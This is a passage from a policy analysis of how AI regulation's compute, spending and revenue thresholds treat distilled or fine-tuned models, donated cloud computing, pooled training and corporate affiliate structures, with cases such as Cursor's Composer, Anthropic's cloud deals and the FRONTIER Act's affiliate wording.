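After the launch, users spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on that model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base accounted for about a quarter of the final model's computing. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the use an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

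Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor did 85% of the computing for it, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% to 50.8% | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
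| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% to 73.0% | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |

The lower Kimi figures are Cursor's measurements and the higher ones are Moonshot's. The difference matters on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software faults in several programming languages, where Composer 2 is 8.6 points better than its base by Cursor's measurement and less than one point better by Moonshot's. Composer 2's largest gain, from 36.0% to 61.3%, came on a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' work. That benchmark is a sensible way to test whether the model suits Cursor's customers, but it is a poor test of general ability.

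Composer 2.5 matched Opus 4.7 on both public tests but trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis, which Cursor quotes, ranked it third on an index of coding agents, at a tenth to a sixtieth of the cost of the stronger settings above it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models, but Composer 2.5's results are still among the strongest that any company reported in 2026 for a model built on another firm's weights.

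Starting from free weights may save a developer only a small share of a model's total training computation. Counting Kimi's own training, Composer 2 took about four times as many operations as Kimi, the model it was built on, and Cursor performed three quarters of them. Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 times as many as Kimi, so Cursor avoided about 15% of the total, whereas s1's developers avoided more than 99.999%. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that computing for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If that continues, shared weights will account for a shrinking part of the finished model's total.

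By a rough estimate, Composer 2.5 is over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and under the American states' 10^26, whether or not the base model's computing counts. Moonshot has reported about 30 trillion tokens of pre-training for Kimi K2 and its successor K2.5 together, which gives K ≈ 6 × 10^24. If Cursor's shares refer to operations, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25, of which Cursor performed about 3.3 × 10^25. On these figures, Cursor also added far more than a third of the original computing, so the Commission would probably treat Cursor as the provider of a new model.

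Nothing suggests that Cursor chose Kimi to stay under a threshold. Cursor gave technical reasons for the choice, and The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points to a commercial motive, since the company needs a fast, cheap programming specialist rather than a generalist. Cursor has also announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be about 4 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold.

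### Turning savings into a legal correction

Pistillo and Villalobos tried to convert results like these into numbers that lawmakers could use. They estimated a saving of up to tenfold from reusing a model and of 20% to 76% from model expansion.

The tenfold figure combines different kinds of measurements. In one source, on a method called kickstarting, trained agents guided a new agent, which matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another, "reincarnated" agents needed 10 to 15 times less computing to match an earlier agent but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. Both results come from reinforcement learning in games and simulations. For language models, the paper cites TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure measures model size, not training compute.

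The paper's only direct comparison for language models at equal performance is the 60% saving from MiniLLM, a 2023 study whose student models trained partly on text they had generated themselves. That saving is a 2.5-fold reduction, well short of tenfold.

In model expansion, a developer copies the weights of a small trained model into part of a larger one and then trains the whole. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. The highest saving in the paper's range, 76.4%, is for an image classifier. The method saved 59.9% on a small GPT-style language model and 39.2% on BERT, so about 60% is a better upper figure for text. All these models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

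These experiments were not designed to measure such savings, and Pistillo and Villalobos call for studies that are. A proper study would train matched models on the same data, with and without help from an existing model, and compare how much computing each needed to reach the same scores. DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning comes close, but it held the base model fixed, not the final score.

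Despite the uncertainty, they offer two remedies for distilled models. A law could cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The *s1* model illustrates problems with both. Google doesn't publish Gemini's training compute, so the university team that made *s1* could not have known whether its teacher exceeded the threshold. And if the count included the Qwen base, at up to 3.5 × 10^24, the team's $19 training run would have produced a model above the lowered European threshold.

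Their separate proposal, to count fine-tuning only above 15% of the original computing, would spare such a team. Fine-tuning *s1* took about 0.0003% of the computing used to train its base model, and fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student took about 0.06%. Cursor's additions to Kimi took 300% and then 570%. The 15% line separates companies that did a lot of training from those that did little, which helps in deciding who can afford to comply, but it's a poor measure of how much a model changed. DeepSeek's student improved far more at mathematics than Composer 2 did at any public coding test, with a tiny fraction of the computing relative to its base model.

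### Copying without permission

The developers of most of these models used open weights or their own teacher models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms of use. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

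Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse and had reasons to want Congress to act. A count of exchanges doesn't show how many of them any company trained on, or how much they helped. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would be less than a fifth of the set it used to train its own student models, but 150 times the set used to train *s1*. DeepSeek has described the pre-training data for R1's base model as ordinary web pages and books, with no synthetic data added deliberately, though it found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

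If the accusation against Moonshot is right, part of Claude's ability may have reached Composer through Kimi. Neither Moonshot's nor Cursor's count of operations would show this. Unauthorised copying isn't in-kind provision, because the teacher model's owner never agreed to supply anything, but it lowers the student model's recorded computing in the same way.

A regulator could look for such models by comparing their scores with their declared computing power, as Erben and colleagues suggested. The comparison would flag a student model whether its developer bought the teacher's outputs, received them from a partner or took them without permission. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the contracts, the teacher's access records and the developers' internal discussions of why they trained the model that way.

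## Records of cloud credits and donated computing

Donated computing time does not change a model's operation count, but it can keep much of the cost off the developer's books. Whether the gift counts toward a spending threshold depends largely on who records the expense.

| Form | Example | Who records the cost | Test based on payment | Test based on market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free start-up credits | About $1 million from several cloud companies | The cloud companies | Misses it | Counts it |
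| Credits or discounts linked to shares | Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic | The developer, for the price it pays | Counts the price, misses any discount | Counts both |
| Public computing grants | $20 million of cloud time that Microsoft gave a US research scheme | The donor or the government | Misses it | Counts it |
| Volunteers' machines | A model that 30 contributors trained together | Each contributor, for its own machines | Misses nearly all of it | Counts it, if the law treats somebody as the developer |

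### Free credits for start-ups

SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI work on several clouds, estimates that a start-up can save up to about $1 million by collecting the free credits that cloud companies publicly offer. The credits expire, and some are only rebates on money the start-up has already spent. Founders told SkyPilot that they had got more credits, or more time to use them, by making cloud companies compete.

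At October's average price of $2.74 for an hour on an Nvidia H100, $1 million in cloud credits buys about 365,000 hours, or 5 × 10^23 operations at 40% of peak speed. That is about a nineteenth of the European Union's compute threshold and less than a hundredth of the American states' thresholds. A start-up generally records only what it pays after credits, so its expenses would not include the free hours. Even so, a gift of this size is too small to matter, because the lowest dollar threshold in any of the bills, Michigan's $5 million for one model, applies only to developers that also spend $100 million a year on computing.

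### What the FTC found

Much larger amounts of computing come from cloud companies that also invest in the developer. The best official account is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 the agency ordered five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents about three partnerships, and staff also used public figures.

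| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investor buys a stake in the developer, and the developer spends a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. Staff called this "circular spending" and concluded that the cloud company is, to a significant extent, investing by providing computing. The arrangement also limits the investor's losses. One cloud company wrote that it could rent the machines to other customers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

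One of the companies had said publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the cloud contract. The internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

This arrangement is less of a problem for a payment test than it may seem, because the developer still pays its cloud bill. If Anthropic spends $4 billion of its investors' money on Amazon's cloud, the full amount counts as Anthropic's spending. At $2.74 an hour, that would buy about 2 × 10^27 operations, although the commitments also cover storage and running finished models for customers.

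A test based on payments misses discounts. The FTC found that some partners received discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones, and Google was advertising about 56% off some AI machines for a three-year commitment. But FTC staff did not study the discounts that other large customers negotiate privately, so the partners may have paid no less than other buyers of their size. If a partner did pay less, the discount could decide whether a rule applies to it. A laboratory that pays $700 million for computing at 40% below the market price receives about $1.17 billion worth, so it would be below a $1 billion threshold measured by payment but above one measured by market value.

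Some help may have no price. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and such partnerships may let companies place engineers in each other's offices. A spending test would count an engineer's time only if one company billed the other for it.

The public version of the report omits the discount rates and much of the detail, and it covers only the three largest partnerships as they stood in September 2024. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

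### The deals of 2025 and 2026

The sums have since grown much larger, and Anthropic disclosed some of the contracts in the prospectus for its public share offering, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26. Seven infrastructure contracts in it total $630 billion, and Anthropic must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. An amended prospectus shows that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. All three companies are also investors in Anthropic.

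Anthropic records computing as an ordinary cost, which came to $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $11.6 billion of revenue, by Tully's figures. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's latest quarterly report lists $8.0 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. It also lists a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing. In the first quarter, Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

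Anthropic's contract with Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, comes closest to payment in kind. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for the rent on its chips. Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. The 9% yearly interest is also added to the debt instead of being due in cash each quarter.

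*Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease by issuing notes that the holder could convert into shares. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its public offering.

A test that counted only cash would leave out the part of the rent that Anthropic covers with notes until Anthropic repaid the notes, and might never count it if Broadcom took shares instead. A test of amounts "paid or incurred", like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would count the rent as it fell due. A customer ordinarily incurs the cost of a service when the supplier provides it, not when the companies sign a long commitment, so most of the $630 billion would enter Anthropic's total gradually.

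Other deals put a separate company between the chip maker and the laboratory. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Anthropic will pay rent instead of the purchase price, which spreads its spending over the lease.

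Suppliers can also pay their customers in shares. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD chips and AMD's share price rose. Those shares were worth about $26 billion just before the announcement. OpenAI still pays for the chips, so a test based on payments would count their price, but its accountants would generally subtract the value of the shares from the cost. Spending measured from the accounts could therefore be much lower than spending measured from the invoices.

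These filings leave large gaps. Anthropic's exhibits black out the price of a group of chips and the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding, as Rijo notes, so an outsider can't work out whether Anthropic pays less than the market price. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Akamai disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, which the prospectus doesn't attribute to Akamai by name.

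Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. If two large companies with professional auditors can differ by that much, a regulator will struggle to value the shares that a private start-up trades for computing.

### Public computing

Governments also give away computing, mainly to researchers and small companies that cannot afford to rent it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on federal supercomputers and on machines that companies donate. Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits, which at $2.74 an hour would buy about 10^25 operations. A single team would need roughly the whole donation to reach the European threshold, but the pilot divides its resources among many projects.

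The European Union's "AI factories" are centres built around public supercomputers, with free access for some start-ups and researchers. One of them uses JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, the whole machine could perform 10^25 operations in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. The hardware is large enough, but its operators would have to turn away nearly all their other users during such a run. The European Commission's 2025 plan for larger "gigafactories" called for about 100,000 chips at each site, enough for 10^26 operations in about a month at H100 speeds.

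California's SB 53 would set thresholds for developers and create CalCompute, a cloud platform owned by the state or a public university, with staff to help people use it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 14-member group must design CalCompute by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money. If the University of California runs the platform, the university may accept private donations for it.

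SB 53 calls for a design for CalCompute but doesn't set its size, so CalCompute cannot yet supply computing power for any training run. If it later gave a start-up enough for a run above 10^26 operations, the start-up would be a frontier developer under SB 53, but the heavier duties would still depend on the start-up's revenue.

### Training on pooled machines

In decentralised training, a developer trains one model on computers in several places. One company may use several of its own data centres, perhaps because no single site has enough electricity, or many owners may lend machines to a shared project. Hyperdimensional's 2024 *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* compares the extreme form of decentralised training to Folding@home, in which volunteers let their idle computers run protein simulations.

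Training across distant sites is difficult because each group of chips keeps adjusting its own copy of the weights, and the copies must agree. Chips in one building exchange these changes over very fast cables, but connections between sites are slower and have longer delays. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before sharing its changes, though the copies drift apart in the meantime.

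In 2024 Hyperdimensional described it as unclear whether developers could divide a training run among data centres with different owners. Later that year the company Prime Intellect showed that they could, at least for a small model. Its INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, using machines that 30 independent contributors supplied across three continents. By the usual formula of six operations per weight per token, the training took 6 × 10^22 operations, or about $115,000 of computing at $2.74 an hour. The American threshold is about 1,700 times as many operations.

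A run of 10^26 operations would be worth about $190 million at the same price. If 1,000 contributors supplied equal shares of the computing, each would bear $190,000 of the cost, and the organiser might pay only for staff and software. No one would then count as a large spender under a rule based on payments. A rule based on the value of the computing would count the full $190 million, but the law would still have to name the person responsible for it.

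California's compute threshold raises a similar problem. The organiser of a donated-computing project trains the model, but a lawyer could argue that the contributors used the computing power. That argument is probably the weaker one, since the organiser directs every machine. The question is easier to settle in New York and Illinois, where a group acting in concert can count as one person.

### Asking the provider

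A regulator that distrusts a developer's figures could ask the developer's cloud provider, which already records which chips each customer used, for how long and at what price. From the chip-hours and the price charged, the regulator could estimate how many operations the developer ran and how large any discount was. The developer's own accounts usually show only the price.

The closest American proposal to a record of donated computing came from the Commerce Department in January 2024 and was aimed at foreign customers. Cloud companies would have had to verify these customers' identities and report those who trained large models with abilities that could help in cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have recorded a cloud company's gift to an American start-up. SB 1047 would have placed a similar duty on anyone whose customer used enough computing to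 train a covered model, but Newsom vetoed it.

Hyperdimensional predicted that the department would finish its rule and that the rule would almost certainly become public policy. The department had not finished it by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reports on training. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order from January 2021.

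These reporting rules also need a threshold, because checking every cloud customer would be a huge burden. A provider can't know what a model will be able to do before the customer trains it, which was one of Hyperdimensional's objections to the Commerce proposal. The natural threshold is therefore a number of operations, but a customer can stay under it by dividing its work among providers.

Suppose each provider must report customers that use more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer could split a 10^26 run equally among four providers, so that none would see more than 2.5 × 10^25. It would not need decentralised training, because it could save the weights after each quarter and load them on the next provider's machines. The developer would still be over California's threshold, so concealing the total would be evasion.

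Lowering the reporting threshold makes this much harder. With a threshold of 10^24 operations, the developer would need at least 100 providers, and few companies could supply suitable clusters. But 10^24 operations cost only about $1.9 million at October's prices, so the reports would cover many ordinary businesses. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, which concerns export controls, recommends monitoring use below the threshold for signs that customers are splitting up their work. A regulator could limit the burden by asking for a yearly total per customer instead of an investigation of each one. It would also need to match accounts that the same customer holds under different names.

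Privacy is a harder objection. A bill for chip-hours doesn't show whether the chips were used for training or for answering customers' questions, and a busy chatbot could use as many chips as a large training run. To find out, a provider would have to examine how the chips were used or ask the customer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own models, so a competitor would learn about the customer's plans. The FTC warned that these companies' partnerships with AI developers already give them sensitive technical and business information that they may be able to use in their own products. A reporting rule could avoid adding to this by having providers send only totals to the regulator and having developers explain those totals to it directly.

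Providers that invest in a developer profit when its value rises, so they are less independent witnesses. Tech Policy Press published a proposal that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies disclose, require cloud companies to report the share of their cloud revenue that comes from businesses they have invested in or lent to. That would show how common circular spending is, but it would miss free computing, which produces no revenue.

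Some laboratories are also moving away from the cloud. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun in some cases to buy chips and equip data centres that other companies operate. The company that will lease Broadcom's chips to Anthropic provides equipment, not a cloud service, and may have no record of what Anthropic runs on it. A rule written for cloud companies would not cover this arrangement unless it also applied to the chips' owner or the data centre's operator.

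### Credits and avoidance

There is no documented case of a developer using credits or donated computing to stay below an AI threshold. One reason is that the spending tests that free computing could get around are all in bills, proposals and provisions that never took effect. The laws that the EU and the three states have enacted count operations or revenue instead.

The available records suggest commercial motives. The FTC asked for documents explaining the strategy behind each of the three partnerships, and the reasons it published concern selling cloud services, gaining access to technology and limiting losses. This is fair evidence about those deals, but FTC staff were studying competition and had no reason to look for attempts to avoid AI rules.

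The public record is also most complete for the companies that would gain least from donated computing. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than thirty times the states' threshold for a whole year, so no amount of free computing would exempt it. The developer most likely to benefit is a private company with few sales and a budget just above a proposed spending threshold. Such a company doesn't have to publish its cloud contracts, and its provider, even if publicly traded, wouldn't normally name a customer of that size.

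## Company structures and the affiliate test

Aggregation rules count a parent company's sales toward a laboratory's revenue. A laboratory with no revenue of its own is over the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53 if its parent has $600 million in sales, even from an unrelated business such as furniture.

The text on Counsel Stack defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". That covers a parent, a subsidiary, a subsidiary's own subsidiary, and a sister company with the same owner. The New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts use the same words.

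### What counts as control

None of the three laws defines control. Their wording closely follows a definition in federal securities rules, so a court would probably look there. Those rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise.

A shareholder with most of the votes has control. With less than half, control depends on who holds the other votes, who appoints the directors and what the contracts allow. In 2018 a Delaware judge let a lawsuit go ahead on the theory that Elon Musk could have controlled Tesla with a 22% stake because of his influence over the board. A much larger stake may not give control if it carries no votes.

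Other rules use fixed percentages. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft bill for Congress, defines control as holding 25% of the voting interests, having the right to appoint most of the governing body, or otherwise exercising a controlling influence. American banking law has long used much the same three tests.

| Rule | What counts as control | Does a 49% stake without votes count? |
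|---|---|---|
| Federal securities rules | Power to direct management and policies | Only if contracts or other ties give that power |
| US merger notification, for corporations | 50% of the votes, or a contractual right to name half the directors | No |
| US bank ownership | 25% of a class of voting shares, choosing most directors, or a controlling influence | Probably, because the Federal Reserve generally presumes control from a third of total equity |
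| Ball's draft | 25% of the votes, appointing most of the governing body, or a controlling influence | Only through a controlling influence |
| California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act | Not defined | Probably not, unless contracts add to it |

### The FRONTIER Act's missing word

The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also combines a developer's figures with those of its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate is much odder. An affiliate is an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that "through such intermediary" is under the other's control or shares a controller with it. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover direct control, so a company that directly owns 100% of a laboratory is not its affiliate but would become one by putting an empty holding company between them.

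This looks like a drafting slip. The usual formula covers both direct control and control through intermediaries, but the bill keeps only the second. It is hard to think of a reason to count a grandparent company but not a parent. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and does not indicate that direct owners were meant to be left out.

The bill has other signs of hasty editing. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered, so no such subsection exists. The drafters evidently meant the twelfth definition, since L is the twelfth letter. They seem to have switched from letters to numbers without updating the references.

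The sponsors have not corrected the affiliate wording, which already appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. By July they had added spending tests and a third tier of developers but left the affiliate definition unchanged. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the text introduced in July.

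If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a court might read it as covering direct control too, since courts sometimes correct obvious mistakes. But the Supreme Court has also enforced awkward wording and left Congress to fix it, and a developer facing fines of up to $1 million a day would argue that it could rely on the text. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to redefine affiliates. Changing "through an intermediary" to "directly or through an intermediary" would fix the problem.

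### A parent, a laboratory and a data-centre company

Suppose a parent company directly and wholly owns both a laboratory and a data-centre company. Each year the parent earns $1 billion from businesses unrelated to AI. The laboratory earns $40 million and spends $250 million on development, and it has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The data-centre company earns $300 million from outside customers. It also spends $150 million a year running machines that the laboratory uses free of charge for training.

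Under the state laws, the three companies' revenue adds up to $1.34 billion, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors probably meant it, 36 months of development spending comes to $1.2 billion, which puts the laboratory in the large tier. The free computing doesn't keep the laboratory out of that tier, because the data-centre company's costs count too.

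The parent then sells part of the laboratory. It keeps 49% of the shares, but the founders hold all the votes. The data-centre company still supplies free computing. The parent can no longer direct the laboratory, so no other company's figures are added to the laboratory's.

| Structure | Yearly revenue, state laws | Large in the states? | 36 months of spending, FRONTIER Act | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
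|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent owns both companies, direct control counts | $1.34 billion | Yes | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Parent owns both companies, FRONTIER Act read literally | $1.34 billion | Yes | $750 million | No |
| Parent owns both through an empty holding company | $1.34 billion | Yes | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Parent has 49% of the laboratory without votes | $40 million | No | $750 million | No |

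Even on the literal reading, a regulator could argue that the parent is the intermediary between its two subsidiaries, which would bring the data-centre company's spending back into the total. However, the parent is above both companies in the corporate structure, not between them.

In the 49% structure, the laboratory stays out of the federal tier only because the computing is free. If the data-centre company billed it $100 million a year, the laboratory's own spending would reach $1.05 billion over 36 months, which would put it in the tier. Under the state rules, the laboratory's low sales are enough to limit it to the lighter duties of a frontier developer. The data-centre company has no duties under those rules, because supplying computing does not make it a developer.

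If the parent's 49% carried votes, control would depend on who held the other 51%. If the founders held it as a block, they would still control the laboratory. If hundreds of small investors held it, the parent would win almost every vote and would probably have control. Ball's draft would treat the parent as an affiliate in both cases, because 49% is above its 25% threshold.

After the sale, the founders could change the laboratory's plans or take its best model to a competitor, so the parent would want contracts that prevent this, such as a veto over budgets, an exclusive licence or a right to withdraw the computing power. Each of these makes it easier to argue that the parent controls the laboratory by contract. A single veto meant to protect an investment would rarely amount to control, but a long list of vetoes might.

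### Large stakes without control

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the best-known example of profit rights being separated from control. For years Microsoft was entitled to a large share of the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm, which a non-profit governed. In December 2023 a Microsoft spokesman said the company owned no part of OpenAI and was entitled only to a share of its profits.

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%. The Foundation appoints all the directors and can remove them, so it controls the company despite holding a smaller stake than Microsoft. OpenAI said the new structure would make it easier to raise money while keeping the non-profit in charge.

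The UK's competition authority closed its inquiry into the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, after more than a year. It concluded that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, a lower degree of power than control, and had not since gained control. The affiliate rules do not affect OpenAI's own duties, because its sales are many times $500 million. But lawyers for a smaller laboratory could cite the case as a precedent, since even $13.75 billion and an exclusive supercomputer did not amount to control.

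Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, came closer to the worked example. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for non-voting shares in June 2025, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work while keeping his seat on Scale's board. Meta said it wanted to deepen the two companies' work on data for AI models, and Scale said it would remain independent. Google and OpenAI, two of Scale's other customers, soon moved work elsewhere, evidently because they thought a non-voting investor might still have influence or see their plans.

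Scale did not train frontier models, so no AI threshold was at stake. The missing votes did matter under merger law.

### Licences, hires and merger notification

American law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. In 2026 this applies when the buyer would hold voting shares or assets worth more than $133.9 million. For holdings worth up to $535.5 million, it generally applies only if one side has at least $267.8 million in yearly sales or total assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above that, the companies' size doesn't matter.

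The rule does not cover non-voting shares, so Meta's purchase did not require a notification even though it was more than 100 times the threshold. Hiring people does not count as buying an asset, and in general neither does taking a licence to technology that the owner can still license to others. A company can therefore obtain a start-up's technology and most of its staff without buying the start-up.

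In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI developer Inflection, and most of Inflection's staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection carried on with a new chief executive and a different business. Microsoft said the deal let it recruit a team to speed up its Copilot assistant while Inflection pursued its own plans.

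| Deal | Reported payment | What the buyer received |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Licence, most of the staff |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | Licence, about two-thirds of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Licence, the founders and part of the research team |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Licence, the chief executive and part of the research team |
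| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Licence, the founder and other senior staff |

European regulators judged the Inflection deal by its substance rather than its legal form. The UK authority decided in September 2024 that the deal was a merger, because the team and its know-how amounted to a business, and then cleared it. Germany's competition office also considered it a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review. The European Commission took a similar view, but a court ruling that same month removed its basis for taking the case.

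In the United States, the FTC reportedly began examining in 2024 whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid notification, and it asked Amazon about its deal with Adept. The Justice Department reportedly looked at Google's deal with Character.AI. Neither agency had brought a case over these deals by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the agency would look at deals of this kind.

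Under an existing FTC rule, if companies use a device to avoid notification, the agency must ignore the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal. An AI law could adopt a similar general anti-avoidance clause, but it would have the same weakness. The agency has to prove purpose, and a buyer can reply that it wanted only the engineers.

These deals are better evidence that firms design around legal thresholds than anything in the AI record, though the threshold here is in merger law. They would be a poor way to escape AI rules, because the engineers move to a buyer far above every revenue and spending threshold, and the start-up receives a fee that counts as revenue.

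The same contracts could also let a large laboratory supply a start-up it did not control, by licensing its weights to the start-up and lending it 50 engineers without charge. The start-up would record no revenue and almost no spending, and neither company would have to report a merger to competition authorities.

### Shared data centres

Data centres now cost so much that even the richest companies share ownership of them. In October 2025 Meta put its Hyperion site in Louisiana into a joint venture worth about $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%, but Meta builds the site, manages it and rents all of it. Meta said this gave it speed and flexibility. The arrangement also keeps the venture's debt off Meta's balance sheet.

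OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, their data-centre company, in January 2025, with SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. If control means power over management and policies, a contract that divides responsibility this way gives each company some control.

When two companies each own half of a venture that trains a frontier model, both control it under the merger rules, because 50% is enough. Under ordinary accounting, usually neither does, and neither includes the venture's revenue in its own. The state laws don't settle which test applies. If neither owner has control, the venture is a developer, neither owner counts as its affiliate, and its own revenue may be close to zero.

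The companies behind these projects are all already large, so none of them would gain from that. The structure would matter more to two medium-sized companies that each wanted a frontier model and had less to lose by sharing one.

### Laboratories with money and few sales

Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product. The company said from the start that its business model would protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had released anything.

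Safe Superintelligence is probably the closest real case to the laboratory in the worked example. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly invested in it, and it trains on Google's chips. A minority investor like Alphabet is not an affiliate unless it has control, so Alphabet's revenue would not count toward Safe Superintelligence's. There is no public evidence that Safe Superintelligence has trained a model above 10^26 operations or that it gets its computing below cost.

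The sponsors of the federal bill seem to have noticed laboratories like these. Under the June draft, a company counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had earned more than $50 million in the previous year. The July bill dropped that condition for the basic duties, so a laboratory without sales would have those duties but would still be outside the large tier.

### Closing the gaps

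Defining control would be the simplest improvement. Ball's version would cover voting stakes of 25% or more, and lawmakers could add the Federal Reserve's presumption that anyone holding a third of total equity has control. That would make the parent in the worked example an affiliate again. Export-control officials have tried a flat 50% ownership line, and tax law groups companies by fixed percentages. A fixed line is easy to apply, but an investor can stay just below it by holding 32% instead of 33.4%.

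A low percentage threshold would also include investors who have nothing to do with a laboratory's plans. A venture fund with a quarter of the votes in each of 40 start-ups would make all 40 affiliates of one another. Under a revenue test, a small laboratory could then cross $500 million because of sales by companies it had never dealt with. Ball's draft limits this harm by adding up only spending on frontier AI research.

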